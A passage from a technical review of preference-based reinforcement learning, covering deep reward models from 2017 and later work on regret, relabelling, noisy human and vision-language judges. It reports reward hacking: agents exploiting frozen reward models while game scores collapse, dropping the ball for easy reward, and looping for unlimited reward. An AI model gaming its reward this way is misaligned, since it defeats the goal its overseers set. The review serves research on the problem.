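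The three parts marked as new depend on one another. An agent that plays from the screen needs a reward model that can take in images, and it can't practise every comparison from the same starting position. Reviewer 2 was right that most of the algorithm already existed. But the claim that there were no major difficulties doesn't fit well with Wirth's dissertation of the same year, in which Wirth described the sum over steps as an obstacle to fitting deep networks, or with the eight months Rahtz needed to get a simpler version working.

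### Were the 2016 features hand-coded?

Christiano and colleagues describe the rewards of Akrour and co-authors as linear in hand-coded features. That description doesn't quite fit the 2016 method, whose features were either a table covering every square or bumps that the algorithm placed on visited states. Still, the judge's answers could change only the weights of these features.

Such bumps work for states with two or four numbers but not for states with thousands. Suppose that each number in a state varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two random states with d numbers then averages 2d, and its standard deviation is √(8d). Relative to the average, the spread is

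√(8d) / 2d = √(2/d)

For a state with two numbers, the spread is as large as the average distance. For an Atari input, with 28,224 numbers, it is only 0.8% of the average, so almost every state is about equally far from the centre of any bump. If the bumps are narrow, the features are close to zero nearly everywhere, and if they are wide, the features have nearly the same value everywhere. Real pixels aren't independent, so game images are easier to handle than this calculation suggests, but it shows why a method that depends on distances between raw states has trouble with inputs this large.

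The true rewards for the robots, however, were at most quadratic in the inputs, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. For a robot with 20 inputs, a linear model could represent any such reward with 230 features (the inputs, their squares and the products of all pairs). Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann had already used 700 features for a pendulum. A linear model might therefore have done as well as the network on these tasks, but Christiano and colleagues didn't test one. On Atari, the same approach would mean fitting weights for about 398 million features from 5,500 answers.

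The Atari games are therefore the main evidence that the deep reward model mattered. This evidence is indirect because the 2017 paper reports no results for the 2016 method on any task. Christiano and colleagues included pole balancing as an example of the kind of task used in earlier work, but it wasn't one of the four tasks from 2016. Wirth and colleagues complained in their survey that researchers tested their algorithms on such different tasks, with such different settings, that the algorithms couldn't be compared satisfactorily.

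### Clips that start in different states

Reviewer 1 had also asked whether the two trajectories in a query differed because the policy was random or because they started in different states. In the published version, both reasons apply. Christiano and colleagues didn't assume they could reset the environment to a chosen state, so the two clips in a query generally start in different states.

Yet in their survey, published the same month as the conference, Wirth and colleagues write that they knew of no algorithm that could handle preferences between trajectories with different initial states, even though they discuss the 2017 method elsewhere in the survey. They submitted the first version in December 2016 and revised it in November 2017, so the sentence may predate the method. They may also have meant that no algorithm corrects for the difference between initial states, which was still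 true.

The 2017 formula has no term for the starting state. It compares only the rewards within the two clips, and Christiano and colleagues instructed the judges to do the same. Suppose that in one clip of Pong the agent wins an easy point, and in the other it saves a ball that looked lost. The first clip has the higher score, though a judge might well prefer the second. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that different starting states complicate the interpretation of people's answers, and their evidence that the method works despite this is that the agents still learned.

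This still improves on the earlier requirement, because the system can use clips from anywhere in a long game. It works in practice but doesn't solve the problem that the survey describes. Wirth and colleagues suggested accounting for the expected value of the initial states and basing preferences on advantage, which measures how much better or worse an action is than the alternative. Others later developed a very similar idea.

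### The survey's verdict

The survey's authors, Wirth, Fürnkranz, Neumann and Akrour, include the main developers of the earlier methods closest to the 2017 one. They would have had good reason to say so if Christiano and colleagues had merely repeated their work, but they credited the deep method with greatly improving scalability, allowing more expressive rewards and overcoming the scaling problems of kernel-based methods.

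In their survey, they also noted that the approach needed a large number of preferences. They saw a choice between making kernel methods work on larger problems and making deep networks work with less data. They qualified their praise by calling MuJoCo and Atari "more complex toy domains". They also recommended that the field draw on recent successes in deep reinforcement learning, which suggests that the direction of the 2017 work was fairly obvious to specialists. That direction could still have been hard to follow, though, and they had not followed it themselves.

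### Why the deep fit isn't convex

The survey contains one technical mistake about the deep method. Wirth and colleagues call its utility function "not linear in the features, but convex", and give this as the reason gradient methods can fit it. Gradient methods can fit it, but they only need a slope to follow. Convexity is a stronger property, which requires that the function's value halfway between any two points is never higher than the average of its values at those points.

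The plain Bradley-Terry loss for one answer is

L = log(1 + exp(−Δ))

where Δ is the lead of the preferred clip. This is convex in Δ. In a linear model, Δ is a weighted sum, so the loss is also convex in the weights. A network multiplies the weights of one layer by those of the next, which breaks this property.

Take a delivery robot again, with a judge who prefers a run with three parcels to a run with one. The network has two hidden units. Each computes max(0, u × parcels) and multiplies the result by v, and the score is the sum of the two products:

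| Weights | Unit 1 (u, v) | Unit 2 (u, v) | Lead | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only unit 1 counts parcels | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 2 | 0.13 |
| Only unit 2 counts parcels | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.13 |
| Halfway between them | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.31 |

If the loss were convex, it couldn't be higher than 0.13 at the halfway point.

With a convex loss, an algorithm that can no longer improve the fit by small changes has found the best possible fit. Training a neural network has no such guarantee and may stop at a poor fit. Two networks that start with different random weights can also fit the same answers equally well but give different predictions for new clips.

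The 10% error allowance would remove the guarantee even for a linear model, because it makes the loss non-convex. With the allowance, an answer's influence on the model weakens as the contradiction between them grows, which can't happen with a convex loss.

This guarantee was limited, so losing it matters less than it may seem. In 2016, only the linear program had it, because the Bayesian likelihood contains a step function. The guarantee also covered only how well the reward fits the answers, and a reward that fits them perfectly can still lead to bad behaviour in situations that no answer covers. Wirth and colleagues themselves note that the link between the loss that measures this fit and the quality of the policy is generally unclear.

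### When preferences beat the true reward

With 1,400 answers from the simulated judge, the robots did slightly better than robots that learned from the true reward. Reviewer 3 expected them to do strictly worse, because simulated preferences are derived from the true reward and contain less information. That conclusion follows only if the learning algorithm makes perfect use of its reward. TRPO improves the policy in small steps for a limited time, so it may find the same good policy much sooner with one reward than with another.

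Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may be slightly better shaped. Shaping means giving extra rewards that guide the agent towards its goal. They argue that their procedure gives positive rewards to all behaviour that typically comes before high reward.

This could happen even with a judge that only adds up true rewards. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each hop, and in every clip so far it has bent its knee just before hopping. Nobody could tell from the judge's answers which movement earned the point. In a linear model with one weight for each movement, a penalty on squared weights favours splitting the credit, because the penalty is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for two weights of 0.5 but 1 for a single weight of 1. The robot would then earn something for bending its knee, which could help it discover the hop. If it learned to bend its knee without hopping, later answers would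 have to correct the reward.

The robots' true rewards already gave plenty of guidance, which weakens this explanation. Those rewards depended on distances, positions and velocities, which change at every step. Shaping should help more in games where points are rare, yet in most of the Atari games, training on the simulated judge's answers did no better than training on the true score. But the Atari rewards were also harder to learn, which could have hidden any benefit from shaping.

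Reviewer 3 had read another explanation, that the learned reward is smoother than the true one, and didn't find it satisfying. The published paper refers to shaping instead, so the explanation may have changed after the review. Smoothing is still plausible, because the system averages three networks, whose outputs usually change gradually with the input. However, one ablation is evidence against it as a full explanation. A network trained to predict each clip's true total reward should have smoothed the reward in a similar way, but on the robots it did much worse than one trained on comparisons. The totals were also hard to predict, so this test doesn't rule smoothing out.

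The agents trained on the learned reward may also have had two advantages unrelated to preferences. The system rescaled the learned reward to a standard deviation of 1, but the paper doesn't mention rescaling the true reward. It also describes TRPO's entropy bonus only for agents that learned from the reward model. If the comparison agents had neither, they may have learned more slowly for that reason.

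The changes to the tasks raise a similar doubt. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large torques and replaced early endings with a penalty. They don't state whether the agents that learned from the true reward trained on the altered tasks or the original ones. If those agents trained on the originals, they were partly working towards a different goal from the one used to score the results. The difference in results was also small, and each curve averages only five runs, so chance may have contributed.

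The results with human judges are easier to explain. On Ant and Enduro, people's answers contained helpful information that the true reward lacked or expressed poorly, so the information argument doesn't apply to these results.

### Do people judge by reward or by regret?

Reviewer 1's suspicion about value later became a research question. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compared two accounts of how people judge a clip. In the usual account, people go by the partial return, which is the sum of the rewards in the clip. In the alternative, they go by regret, or how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. When the outcomes of actions are certain, the regret of a clip is

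regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards + V*(end))

V* is the total reward that the best policy would collect from a given state onwards.

Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, and both clips begin five steps away from it. In the first clip the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in the second it takes two steps away:

| Clip | V*(start) | Sum of rewards | V*(end) | Regret |
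|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −5 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Away from the goal | −5 | −2 | −7 | 4 |

The partial returns are equal, so the usual Bradley-Terry formula predicts that a judge will choose each clip half the time. Replacing partial return with regret changes the prediction to 98% for the first clip. The full definition of regret removes the effect of luck, so buying a lottery ticket is still a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

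Knox and colleagues also proved that if the answers follow regret, unlimited answers are always enough to recover a reward with the same best policies as the true one. The best policy's clips have zero regret and all others have more, so the top-ranked clips contain exactly the best actions.

Partial return has no such guarantee. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The risky action is better on average, but if the win were only 9, the safe action would be better. A judge who never makes mistakes ranks the win first, the safe result second and the loss last in both cases, so you can't tell from the answers which action is better. The simulated judge of 2017 made no mistakes, since it always chose the clip with the higher total.

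Partial return also fails in tasks that can end early. Adding 2 points to every step in the goal example turns each step's loss of 1 into a gain of 1, so the agent should avoid the goal for as long as possible. Yet comparisons between clips of equal length stay the same. Christiano and colleagues had made every episode the same length because early endings would give hints about the task. Knox and colleagues suggest that this common practice may also be partly due to the poor results of partial return in tasks of varying length. A third failure is that comparisons of single steps, the usual form of feedback for language models, contain no information about the right discount factor.

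To find out how people actually judge, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online and taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van earned 50 dollars for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and most other moves cost 1 or 2 dollars. Each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing participants who seemed not to understand the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

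On answers held out from the fit, the average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the partial return model and 0.69 for random guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 0.57, 0.54 and 0.50 for the answer a person actually gave. The regret model was better, but neither model predicted individual answers well. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's situation more, which supports Reviewer 1's suspicion.

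With about 180 or more of these answers, the rewards learned with both models always led to a nearly optimal policy. With about 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often. The researchers had collected part of the data only to improve the partial return model's performance, and without that part it did worse than a random policy. In a separate test on 100 randomly generated delivery tasks, each model learned from simulated answers that followed its own assumptions, and the regret model did better for every number of answers.

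These experiments all use variations of one small game whose rewards the participants had learned beforehand, which makes regret easier to judge than it would be in an unfamiliar game. Unlike the van players, the 2017 contractors were told to decide only on events they saw in the clip, so they may have judged more by partial return. Using regret also takes more computation, because the program has to estimate the best policy's value again each time the reward changes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF (2025)* still describes partial return as appealing, since learning a reward with it is simpler and much existing research builds on it.

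### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people judge by regret, most systems since 2017 have fitted the wrong model to their answers. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, asked why those systems nevertheless work. They found that in this case the fitted function approximates the optimal advantage instead of the reward:

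A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

Q* is the total reward from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one.

In the goal example, a step in either direction has a true reward of −1, so the agent can't tell which direction is right until it reaches the goal. A step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. An agent rewarded with these advantages can learn the right direction from a single step. The best policy also stays the same, because the highest possible total is zero and only the best actions achieve it.

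Knox and colleagues tested this in 100 different tasks with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They learned an approximate advantage function from 100,000 simulated answers that always followed regret. Agents that used this function as their reward learned faster than agents that used the true reward. This shows that a reward learned from preferences can be better for training than the true one. It also shows why Reviewer 1's question about how closely the two rewards match isn't a good test by itself, since the advantage differs a lot from the true reward but leads to the same best behaviour.

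The approximation can go wrong in tasks that may end early. If errors in the fit give some loop of actions a positive total, the agent can earn unlimited reward by repeating it forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to finish as soon as possible, even when it should keep going. Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 runs by comparing an agent that treated the learned function as a reward with one that chose the action with the highest advantage in each state. Their performance differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of these the sign of the largest loop total predicted which would do better. Showing the judge what happens after a task has ended, when no more reward is available, reduced the errors but didn't remove them. Knox and colleagues therefore warn against taking their results as a reason to trust partial return.

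### What remains unexplained

The advantage explanation may apply to the human results on Ant and Enduro, though nobody measured whether those judges based their choices on regret. It doesn't explain the result that puzzled Reviewer 3, because the preferences in the 2023 experiments all came from regret, while the simulated judge of 2017 added up the true rewards in each clip and ignored what might happen afterwards. Credit could still spread from a reward to the steps just before it, but only within a 1.5-second clip, and Christiano and colleagues didn't measure whether this happened.

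A direct test would give the agents trained on the true reward the same rescaling, entropy bonus and altered tasks as the agents trained on simulated preferences. If the agents trained on preferences still did better over many more runs, a second test could train the same three networks to predict the true reward of every step and use the average of their predictions as the reward. Any benefit from smoothing should then appear without comparisons, and a remaining gap would suggest that shaping was the cause. The 2017 paper reports neither test.

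## 2018 to 2026: what deep reward models required next

The deep reward models of 2017 needed thousands of answers from a judge who kept answering until training ended. They also relied on the agent finding good behaviour by chance. Researchers working on control tasks later tried to remove these limits. They also questioned whether human judges answer as consistently as simulated ones, and whether a sum of per-step scores can explain human choices.

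### Demonstrations for games that are hard to explore

In Atari games such as Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that moves at random almost never scores. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) point out in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that a judge comparing clips of such an agent can teach it very little, because all the clips look equally bad. Comparisons also convey information slowly, at most 750 bits an hour at the paper's assumed rate of 750 answers an hour.

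They therefore began with recordings of an expert game tester, three to nine episodes per game, and trained the agent as follows:

1. Train the agent to imitate the recordings.
2. Let it play, and have a judge compare 500 pairs of clips from that play.
3. Fit the reward network to the answers, then train the agent on the recordings again, now with the network's scores as rewards.
4. Run 500 rounds of play, new comparisons and further fitting. Each round has 100,000 steps, and the total comes to 6,800 answers.

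The agent learns Q-values with a deep network. For the recorded steps, an extra term in the loss pushes the value of the expert's action above that of every other action by a fixed margin. In some runs the program also produced 1,000 answers without a judge by pairing the agent's early clips with random clips from the recordings and marking the recorded clip as better.

The table shows average scores after 50 million steps, with 6,800 answers from a simulated judge. The third column includes the automatic answers.

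| Game | Preferences only | Preferences and recordings | True score and recordings | The expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 | 16,204 |
| Breakout | 100 | 85 | 310 | 38 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 | 641 |
| Hero | – | 35,000 | 106,000 | 71,023 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | No progress | 3,000 | 4,640 | 33,220 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 11 | −8 |
| Private Eye | No progress | 52,000 | 42,500 | 72,415 |
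| Qbert | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 | 89,210 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 | 74,374 |

The recordings helped most on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Qbert. On Enduro they did harm, because the expert played it badly. Preferences and recordings together beat pure imitation in every game except Private Eye, where they needed the automatic answers as well. (The abstract counts only seven wins.)

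Comparisons show which clip is better but not by how much, and recordings don't remove this limit. In Seaquest, the agent never learned to bring its submarine to the surface, partly because the judge's answers didn't show how much more rescuing divers is worth than shooting enemies. A clip worth 10 points loses to a clip worth 11 and to a clip worth 100, and the judge gives the same answer both times. The model can learn the difference only if the comparisons also happen to include clips with values in between.

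### Training a new agent on a finished reward model

Christiano and colleagues had already seen agents exploit the reward model when all the answers came from the start of training. Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, stopped updating it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This model had learned from answers about every stage of a successful run, so the task should have been easier.

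The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The reward it received from the model kept rising while its game score collapsed. As in 2017, the new agent had probably found situations that no answer had covered and that the model overrated. When a judge is still answering, such behaviour soon appears in the clips, and the next answers correct the model. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward exploitation only with frozen models, though scores sometimes dropped temporarily in ordinary training too, especially when the answers contained errors.

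A reward model that has trained one good agent is therefore still an incomplete description of the task, which weakens the hope that people could teach a task once and reuse the reward model.

Human judges did better than the simulated judge only on BeamRider, and did clearly worse on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. They made mistakes in 5 to 10% of their answers, which mattered little except in Montezuma's Revenge. Their attempts to guide the agent did more damage. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game does not penalize death, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about points, so the agent could gain reward by dropping the ball if an easy hit followed the restart. On Ant and Enduro in 2017, the same kind of guidance had helped.

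### Why old experience needs new labels

The policy gradient methods of 2017 learn from fresh experience and then discard it. This makes them robust to a changing reward, but the agent needs a lot of practice. Off-policy algorithms store the agent's steps in a replay buffer and learn from them many times. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) combined one such algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), with a deep reward model.

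Each step stored in the buffer consists of a state, an action, the next state and a reward. The first three record what happened in the environment, so they stay accurate. The reward is an estimate from the version of the reward model in use at the time, so it can become outdated when the model is updated.

Suppose an early model gives a four-legged robot +1 for rolling onto its back, and after more answers the model gives −1. If three quarters of the stored rolls date from before the change, their average reward is

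0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5

If the replay buffer keeps rewards from an earlier reward model that favored rolling over, the Q-function learns that rolling over is good, although the current model scores it as bad. PEBBLE recomputes every reward in the buffer each time the reward model changes, so all the stored rolls get a reward of −1 without the agent having to collect new experience.

The 2016 method of Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann had already rescored old steps in this way. With a linear model, rescoring takes only a weighted sum of stored features, and the method then solved for a new Q-function directly. PEBBLE has to run each step through the reward networks again and gradually adjust an existing Q-network. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues had also avoided outdated rewards by computing rewards whenever the agent drew old steps for training, instead of storing them. The main text of *PEBBLE*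 cites the 2016 method only in a list of eleven earlier works and doesn't mention that the method reused experience. Relabelling was therefore not new, but its use in a deep off-policy algorithm was an advance, as was the evidence that it reduces the number of answers needed.

### Exploring before the first question

PEBBLE's other component deals with the uninformative clips at the start of training. Before any queries, the agent practises for 10,000 steps with a reward for visiting unfamiliar states:

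r(s) = log ‖s − sₖ‖

Here sₖ is the k-th nearest state in the buffer. A state at distance 1 from sₖ gets a reward of 0 and a state at distance 0.1 gets −2.3, so the agent spreads out and the judge has varied clips to compare. In 2011, Akrour and colleagues had used a bonus for visiting different states, but alongside the learned preferences rather than before them.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three simulated walking and running tasks. With 1,400 answers from a simulated judge, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward. Their reimplementation of the 2017 method used a newer policy gradient algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Even with 2,100 answers, this version didn't match PPO trained on the true reward. Because each method was compared with its own reinforcement learning algorithm trained on the true reward, the difference doesn't simply reflect a better algorithm.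 On the four-legged robot, relabelling improved the results significantly and pre-training improved them further.

The researchers also served as judges. They taught the Hopper robot to do a backflip with 50 answers, compared with 900 in 2017, and a four-legged robot to wave a leg with 200. A two-legged robot trained on the benchmark's own reward got the maximum score by walking on one leg, and 200 human answers taught it to use both. These results are video demonstrations, and the people giving the answers knew the method well.

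Robot arm tasks needed many more answers. In a later benchmark, the same three researchers and a colleague gave PEBBLE a budget of 10,000 or 20,000 queries on these tasks. At the 2017 rate of 3 to 5 seconds per query, a person would take between 8 and 14 hours to answer 10,000.

### Simulated judges that make mistakes

That benchmark was Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*. They objected that nearly everyone tested with a simulated judge that never errs, and wrote a program with adjustable faults:

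P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(U₂ − U₁))), where U = Σₜ γ^(H−t) r(sₜ, aₜ)

H is the number of steps in a clip, r is the true reward, and β sets how reliably the judge prefers the better clip. Changing one setting at a time gives six judges:

| Judge | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with the higher total |
| Stochastic | Follows the formula with β = 1, so close calls are nearly random |
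| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Refuses to answer if both totals are low |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the totals are close |
| Myopic | Uses γ = 0.9, so the end of a clip counts most |

Short-sightedness makes a reward of 10 on the first step of a 25-step clip count as 0.8, less than a reward of 1 on the last step.

Lee and colleagues ran PEBBLE and the PPO version of the 2017 method on two walking tasks and two arm tasks, ten times each. PEBBLE did better in most cases. Both methods worked fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal judges, but wrong answers from the Mistake and Stochastic judges often made both do badly. Lee and colleagues do not report that these wrong answers reversed the methods' ranking.

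The order of the judges did change. On the four-legged robot, the Equal and Skip judges were more useful than the Oracle, although the Oracle never gives a wrong answer. This is possibly because the Oracle has to pick a winner even when two clips are nearly identical, which trains the model to score them differently.

How much the choice of queries helped also depended on the task. Picking the pairs the reward model was least certain about worked best on the four-legged robot, where random choice had been hard to beat in the experiments of 2017 and 2018. But *PEBBLE* reports no gain from this method on two easier tasks. Asking more questions early in training, as Christiano and colleagues had done, brought no large benefit on most tasks.

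One experiment in *B-Pref* seems to settle whether the 10% error allowance of 2017 helps with a judge who makes mistakes, but it tests something else. Christiano and colleagues changed the model's prediction from P to 0.9P + 0.05. Lee and colleagues cite them but change the judge's answer instead, from 1 to 0.95 or from 0 to 0.05. The table shows how strongly a single answer pulls on the model when the preferred clip trails by 6:

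| Formula | Pull |
|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.998 |
| Changed answer | 0.948 |
| Changed prediction | 0.043 |

Changing the answer barely reduces the influence of a gross mistake. Lee and colleagues found that changing answers brought only marginal gains on one walking task with 500 queries, but this result is not evidence against the original allowance for mistakes.

### Scores that depend on what came before

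All these methods still gave each step a score that depended only on the current state and action. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, replaced the plain sum with

U(τ) = Σₜ wₜ r̂ₜ

A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, processes the clip in order and computes each reward r̂ₜ from everything in the clip up to step t. A further layer compares every step with every other to compute the weights wₜ, which add up to 1 and may each depend on the whole clip.

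A reward that depends on the history removes a limit that the linear and deep models share, because it can penalise a second visit to the same shelf. Kim and colleagues showed this by using 300 human answers to teach the Hopper to do two backflips in one jump. An agent with a per-step reward failed to learn it, because its pose isn't enough to tell whether it is on the first rotation or the second.

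Their main experiments were offline, which means the agent learned from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and didn't practise. The researchers answered between 100 and 1,000 queries for each of twelve datasets. All the agents used the same offline algorithm. The figures are averages over eight runs, and a higher score is better:

| Reward for training | Maze | Walking and hopping | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
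| Per-step network | 20.2 | 62.4 | 72.8 |
| Network with memory, equal weights | 24.3 | 71.0 | 68.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 49.4 | 83.7 | 74.7 |
| True reward | 58.8 | 84.4 | 78.6 |

The gain is large in the mazes, where the judge needs to see which way the robot is heading, but small on the arm tasks. Kim and colleagues' method produced the best learned reward on nine of the twelve datasets.

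The weights account for less of this than the design suggests. They help fit the judge's answers, but the agent then trains on r̂ₜ alone. The agent's policy also takes only the current state as input, so the agent can be rewarded for something in the past that it cannot remember.

Kim and colleagues also found that the simpler reward models did much better on some tasks when a simulated judge, rather than people, supplied the preferences. The researchers' own answers often differed from the simulated judge's. In one maze example, the person noticed that a robot was facing the right way, which the program did not take into account because it only added up rewards. A ranking of methods based on simulated answers may therefore not hold for human answers.

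### Learning a policy without a reward model

Knox and colleagues had argued that people judge by regret, and that a function fitted to their preferences is therefore closer to an advantage function than to a reward function. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) used this idea to eliminate the reward model.

They work in a version of reinforcement learning in which the agent also gets credit for keeping its choices random, with a constant α setting how much. In this setting the best policy and its advantage function determine each other:

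A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s)

The regret of a clip is the negative of its total advantage, so a judge who goes by regret prefers the clip whose actions the best policy would be more likely to take. Each clip gets the score

S = Σₜ γᵗ α log π(aₜ | sₜ)

and the loss for one answer is the Bradley-Terry loss with these scores in place of summed rewards:

L = −log [ exp(S⁺) / (exp(S⁺) + exp(S⁻)) ]

S⁺ belongs to the preferred clip and S⁻ to the other. Training adjusts the policy directly until it makes the judge's answers likely, without estimating a reward or running reinforcement learning afterwards.

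Suppose two clips have two steps each, and α = γ = 1. If the policy gives every action a probability of 0.5, the clips' scores are equal and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the probability of each action in the preferred clip to 0.8 and lowers that of each action in the other clip to 0.2, the preferred clip becomes (0.8/0.2)² = 16 times as likely as the other, and the loss falls to 0.06.

The plain loss is 0.69 whether the policy gives all four actions a probability of 0.5 or 0.05, although in the second case the policy mostly takes actions that nobody has judged. Hejna and colleagues fix this by multiplying S⁻ by a number λ below 1. With λ = 0.5, the loss rises from 1.10 to 3.04 when the probabilities fall from 0.5 to 0.05, so training keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

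The new method revives the aim of Wilson and colleagues in 2012, who also searched for the policy that the judge has in mind. They measured how well a clip matched that policy by its distance to simulated runs, and their method could handle about 100 parameters. The new method needs only the probability of each recorded action, which a network computes directly, and its policy for camera images had 2.1 million parameters. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method for language models, is a special case of the new method in which each clip is a single step and both clips start from the same state.

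Hejna and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. They compared it with a method that fits a reward and then runs offline reinforcement learning on it. With 10,000 comparisons and a list of positions as input, the new method did better on five tasks. With images as input, the two performed about equally, but the new method trained in 10.2 hours and the other took 16.5.

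These answers came from a program that judged by regret, as the method assumes. The best results also used all of the about 3.1 million possible comparisons among 2,500 clips. Even an efficient sorting procedure would need more than 24,000 comparisons to rank that many clips.

The method had mixed results with the human answers that Kim and colleagues had collected. It scored 109.1 on one hopping dataset, against 86.7 for the Preference Transformer, but 48.3 on one walking dataset, against 76.6. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the judge in the walking dataset chose by a fixed set of rules rather than by regret. The method avoids a per-step reward, but with so few answers, they still had to train a separate network to predict the judge's choice between whole clips, and used it to generate more answers.

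It also learns only from recorded behaviour. The 2018 test with a frozen reward model had shown the value of collecting preferences about new behaviour, but Hejna and colleagues left an online version to future work.

### How noisy are human answers?

In 2025, researchers still often tested methods with an error-free judge. *SENIOR* (2025), which presents a method for choosing queries and guiding exploration, uses one for its six simulated arm tasks, explaining that this saves time and sets an upper limit on performance. In *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) write that most earlier work had not examined errors by the judge.

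The clearest recent comparison of human and simulated answers comes from *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The researchers took the human answers of Kim and colleagues for walking and hopping, and collected new ones for arm tasks from four people without a robotics background. The scores are averages over five runs:

| Dataset | Simulated judge | People |
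|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 105.7 | 109.3 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 108.1 | 90.8 |
| Door open | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Drawer open | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Plate slide | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| Sweep into | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 |

The whole difference comes from the two Walker datasets. On the other five, people did as well as the simulated judge. Two of the simulated judge's scores are identical, including their spread, so one may be a copying error, but this would hardly affect the comparison. So on simple arm tasks, a few untrained people can now replace the simulated judge with little loss.

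Results on a harder task are much less encouraging. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) checked human answers about a simulated hand that manipulates a pen. The answers contradicted the true reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in the other. The paper calls this noise and blames it for its method's weak results on the task. But a judge answering at random would be wrong only half the time, so random mistakes alone are unlikely to explain the 60%. The judges may have looked for something other than what the reward measures, or the reward over a short clip may be a poor guide to who is handling the pen well. In either case, collecting more answers from the same judges would make the model more closely fit a task other than the one the true reward defines.

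Errors that follow a pattern can also change which method is best. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated judges whose mistakes depend on what a clip contains. These judges are more realistic than B-Pref's Mistake judge, which is equally likely to err on any pair. In 2017, judges made this kind of error when they thought a robot was grasping an object but its hand was only blocking the camera's view.

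In most settings, an ordinary method with no protection against errors beat a leading method designed to filter them out. A plausible reason is that such filters discard answers that disagree with the rest. This catches scattered mistakes, but mistakes with a common cause agree with one another, so the filter may discard correct answers instead. Methods that looked robust in tests with random errors may therefore perform worse with real judges than methods with no protection.

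Disagreement between judges is a separate problem. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits several reward networks and mixes them differently for each trajectory, so that one model doesn't have to average incompatible opinions. On standard walking and robot-arm tasks, this predicted preferences more robustly than strong single models, but it doesn't determine whose preference the agent should follow.

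### Vision-language models as judges

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, are a cheaper source of answers than people. Researchers describe the task in words, show the model two images and ask which is closer to the goal. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) used Google's Gemini for all the answers and trained a policy directly on them, without a reward model, as in the method of Hejna and colleagues. It tested this approach on four Meta-World tasks and a real robot arm.

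The quality of vision language models' answers varies widely. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) tested small models on pairs of images from seven robot-arm tasks, asking about each pair in both orders and collecting 10,000 answers per task. On most tasks, the answers were right more often than chance. But on all four Meta-World tasks, at least 80% of the answers favoured the second image.

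A consistent judge would choose the second image exactly half the time, because each image takes each position once. If 80% of the answers favour the second image, then at least 60% of the pairs must have received contradictory answers. Each of those pairs has one right answer and one wrong one. Even if the model judged every other pair correctly, its accuracy could not exceed

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%

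This excludes the rare cases in which the model gave no preference. A program can easily detect the bias, and partly repair it, by asking each question twice and discarding contradictory answers, but it would then lose most of the answers. *SPEAR* (October 2026) treats vision-language models as costly judges that may abstain, and tries to ask them only selected questions.

The 2026 work on reward shaping limits the damage from bad answers in another way. The agent keeps a simple true reward for completing the task, and the answers only determine a bonus for progress:

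bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ is a learned estimate of how far the task has advanced in a given state. With γ = 1, the bonuses around any loop add up to zero, so the agent can't collect reward by going in circles, however wrong Φ is. Even when the answers were close to random, agents did no worse than with the simple reward alone, whereas an earlier method that uses such answers as the reward itself did worse. The drawback is that somebody has to supply a reliable signal of success, which preference-based reinforcement learning was meant to make unnecessary.

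### Corrections on real robots

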